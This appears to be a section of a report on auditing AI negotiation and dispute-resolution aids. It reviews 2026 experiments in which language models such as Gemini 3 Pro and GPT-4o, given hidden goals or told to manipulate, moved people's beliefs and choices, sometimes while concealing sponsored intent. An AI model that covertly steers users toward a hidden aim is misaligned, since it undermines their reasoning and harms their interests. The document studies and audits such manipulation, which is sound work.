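A much larger project at Google DeepMind separated the method from the result. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which comes from the belief or action that follows. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered public policies, investments or health supplements. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they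 gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side. The published counts for the investment task give these percentages:

| | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the fund being promoted, among people who had favoured the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Bet bonus money on their chosen strategy | 62% | 60% | 52% |

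An audit of negotiations should measure the terms people commit to as well as their opinions, because the choice of outcome can greatly change the result. The model beat the cards by nearly 30 points on stated preferences but by 10 or less on willingness to bet money. These two measures aren't interchangeable, since the betting question was about confidence in a strategy, not which fund people chose.

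Counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to measure whether an aid steered an agreement. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two conditions didn't differ significantly in their effects on people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. In difficult cases, the software that counted the tactics agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

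Akbulut and colleagues measure movement towards the model's goal, which could be the safer fund or the riskier one, rather than whether anyone ended up worse off. They argue that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Because the cards were also one-sided, the results show what conversation added to biased written information. Conversation didn't always add anything. In the health task, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened the existing views of 50% of the people whose views could be strengthened, compared with 58% for the cards.

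Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also found that existing methods for detecting manipulative language barely predicted how far people's beliefs moved. In their study, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in most conditions, and reported how strongly they held a related belief before and after. The best correlation with belief change was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness.

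The most useful design for testing an aid that one side pays for is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so if people chose sponsored books more than 20% of the time, the excess had to come from promotion or chance, not the books' quality.

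| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded openly | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A dispute-resolution site could copy this design by running simulated disputes and randomly assigning which side's preferred terms the software promotes. It would need a fairly large sample, since Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

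Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. Participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, and chose again after learning which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, but only 30% to 39% had kept their book at first, so it amounts to roughly one in seven of them. The test is also an imperfect measure of whether people would reopen an agreement, because nobody could swap the sponsored book for a different one. A homeowner who learns that the site favoured the roofer would want to renegotiate rather than accept a token payment for giving up her refund.

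The "Sponsored" label reduced the chatbot's influence by only 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. A more forceful disclosure had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), where 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw each manipulative tactic named as it appeared, with the wording highlighted and an explanation of what the AI might be trying to achieve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim.

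The two results are compatible because a label reveals only that someone has paid, while Smith and colleagues also showed people how the persuasion worked. However, they measured beliefs rather than purchases, and a screen that keeps warning of manipulation gives people a strong hint about how to answer. Every participant had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would make people reject good advice. An audit of concealment should include an honest aid with the same warnings.

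### Can simulated negotiators replace people?

An auditor could have language models play the homeowner and the roofer instead of recruiting people. Simulating thousands of disputes would cost little and harm nobody, but the results would be useful only if the models reacted to a suggested figure as people do, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Simulated users are too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators cooperated too readily, showed little realistic frustration and rated the service too highly. A simulated homeowner that behaved this way would settle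 too often.

Models can also reach results similar to people's while bargaining differently. In one version of the chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues found that groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of language models 62%. But the models made generous offers that others usually accepted, whereas people made offers that looked fairer and that others refused more often. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, people and models also agreed on different prices.

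The measured effect of an anchor also depends on the model. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 322 sales under each condition and scored buyers from 1 for paying their target price to 0 for paying an assumed maximum. It defines susceptibility as the drop in the buyer's score when the seller is instructed to open high. Susceptibility was 0.37 when GPT-4o played both sides and 0.63 with Llama 3. Models that reason at length before replying were less susceptible. An auditor could therefore make the same site look more or less manipulative by choosing a different model. Some average scores were below zero because buyers were not told the maximum and sometimes paid more than it.

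Simulations often find effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes. A simulated audit that finds steering is therefore weak evidence that people would be steered.

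Using several models doesn't solve this, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models with real survey answers to 60 questions in 12 countries, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. An audit compares groups, which helps a little. About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's, but the average error fell only from about 20 percentage points to 17. And if all models overreact to anchors, that error won't cancel between a group that sees £600 and one that sees £800, because the reaction to the figure is what differs between the two groups.

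*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites more encouraging work by Kirk and colleagues, which found that a change in conditions had a similar effect on people and their simulated twins. But individual reactions remain difficult to predict. When Shen and colleagues asked four models how far each participant's belief would move, the predictions correlated with the truth at 0.38 to 0.46, but they were not much more accurate, if at all, than predicting no change for everyone. Predicting no change would have been wrong by just under 16 points on average, while GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points and the other three models by between 15.3 and 16.6.

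A better use of simulations is to combine them with a smaller number of real disputes. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, recommend this for negotiation research, and Hullman and colleagues explain the statistical basis. In its simplest form, the correction is:

Estimated effect = effect in the large simulation + (effect on people − simulated effect) in the matched human sample

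Suppose a large simulation finds that the £800 figure raises refunds by £120 compared with the £600 figure. In a random sample of disputes that both people and models negotiated, the effect is £75 for people and £115 for models. The models overstate the effect by £40 in that sample, so the corrected estimate is £120 minus £40, or £80. The better the simulations predict real settlements, the fewer real settlements this method needs. With a correlation of 0.46, even unlimited simulations would reduce the number needed per group only from 221 to about 175.

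Vaccaro and Curhan value AI negotiators partly because they can stay warm or dominant whatever the other side does. That consistency helps in testing how a negotiator's manner affects an opponent, but an audit of steering needs subjects who waver when people would. Simulated parties are still useful for finding faults in the software, such as a figure that changes depending on who pays, before any real person sees it.

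### Randomising figures in real disputes

Experiments with invented disputes can protect participants fairly easily. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices, excluded people at risk of distress and explained the best options afterwards. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme topics and revealed the AI's hidden aim at the end. A homeowner in a real dispute has a refund at stake, and she came to the site to get her roof fixed rather than to take part in research.

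In the audit, the £600 figure costs the average homeowner £50 compared with no figure, and the £800 figure costs the average roofer £30. The operator doesn't know this beforehand, and that uncertainty is the usual justification for a randomised trial. The trial is harder to defend if earlier results already show who will lose. The operator should therefore decide in advance what results would end the trial early, and an independent ethics committee should approve the plan.

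Informed consent is difficult because fully explaining the test would change the result. A site could tell users that it is testing different suggestions without revealing which one they will see, and let them opt out without penalty. Some users would then trust the suggested figure less, so the audit might underestimate the figure's normal influence, but that seems better than deceiving people about their own money.

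A site can also avoid deception when choosing which figures to show. A few very large refunds can pull the average for similar disputes well above the median, and the site could truthfully show either, clearly labelled. It could also show everyone the same figure, but show it to some people before they make their first offers and to others afterward. Inventing a low "typical refund" to see what happens would be much harder to justify.

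Offering to reopen deals afterwards could be unfair to the roofer, who may already have spent the money or turned down other work because of the settlement. The operator could instead compensate people, paying £50 to each of the 221 homeowners in the £600 group and £30 to each of the 221 roofers in the £800 group, at a total cost of £17,680. The operator shouldn't announce these payments in advance, since people who expect compensation may bargain less carefully.

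The hardest choice is whether to exclude vulnerable people. Excluding them protects those most likely to be harmed by a bad suggestion, but leaves the audit with no evidence about the people the law of undue influence is most meant to protect. One compromise is to include them only in groups that receive independent advice, and use invented disputes to study what happens without advice. Not testing is also risky, because if the site shows £800 to everyone, it may be moving £30 per dispute from roofers to homeowners without either side or the operator finding out.
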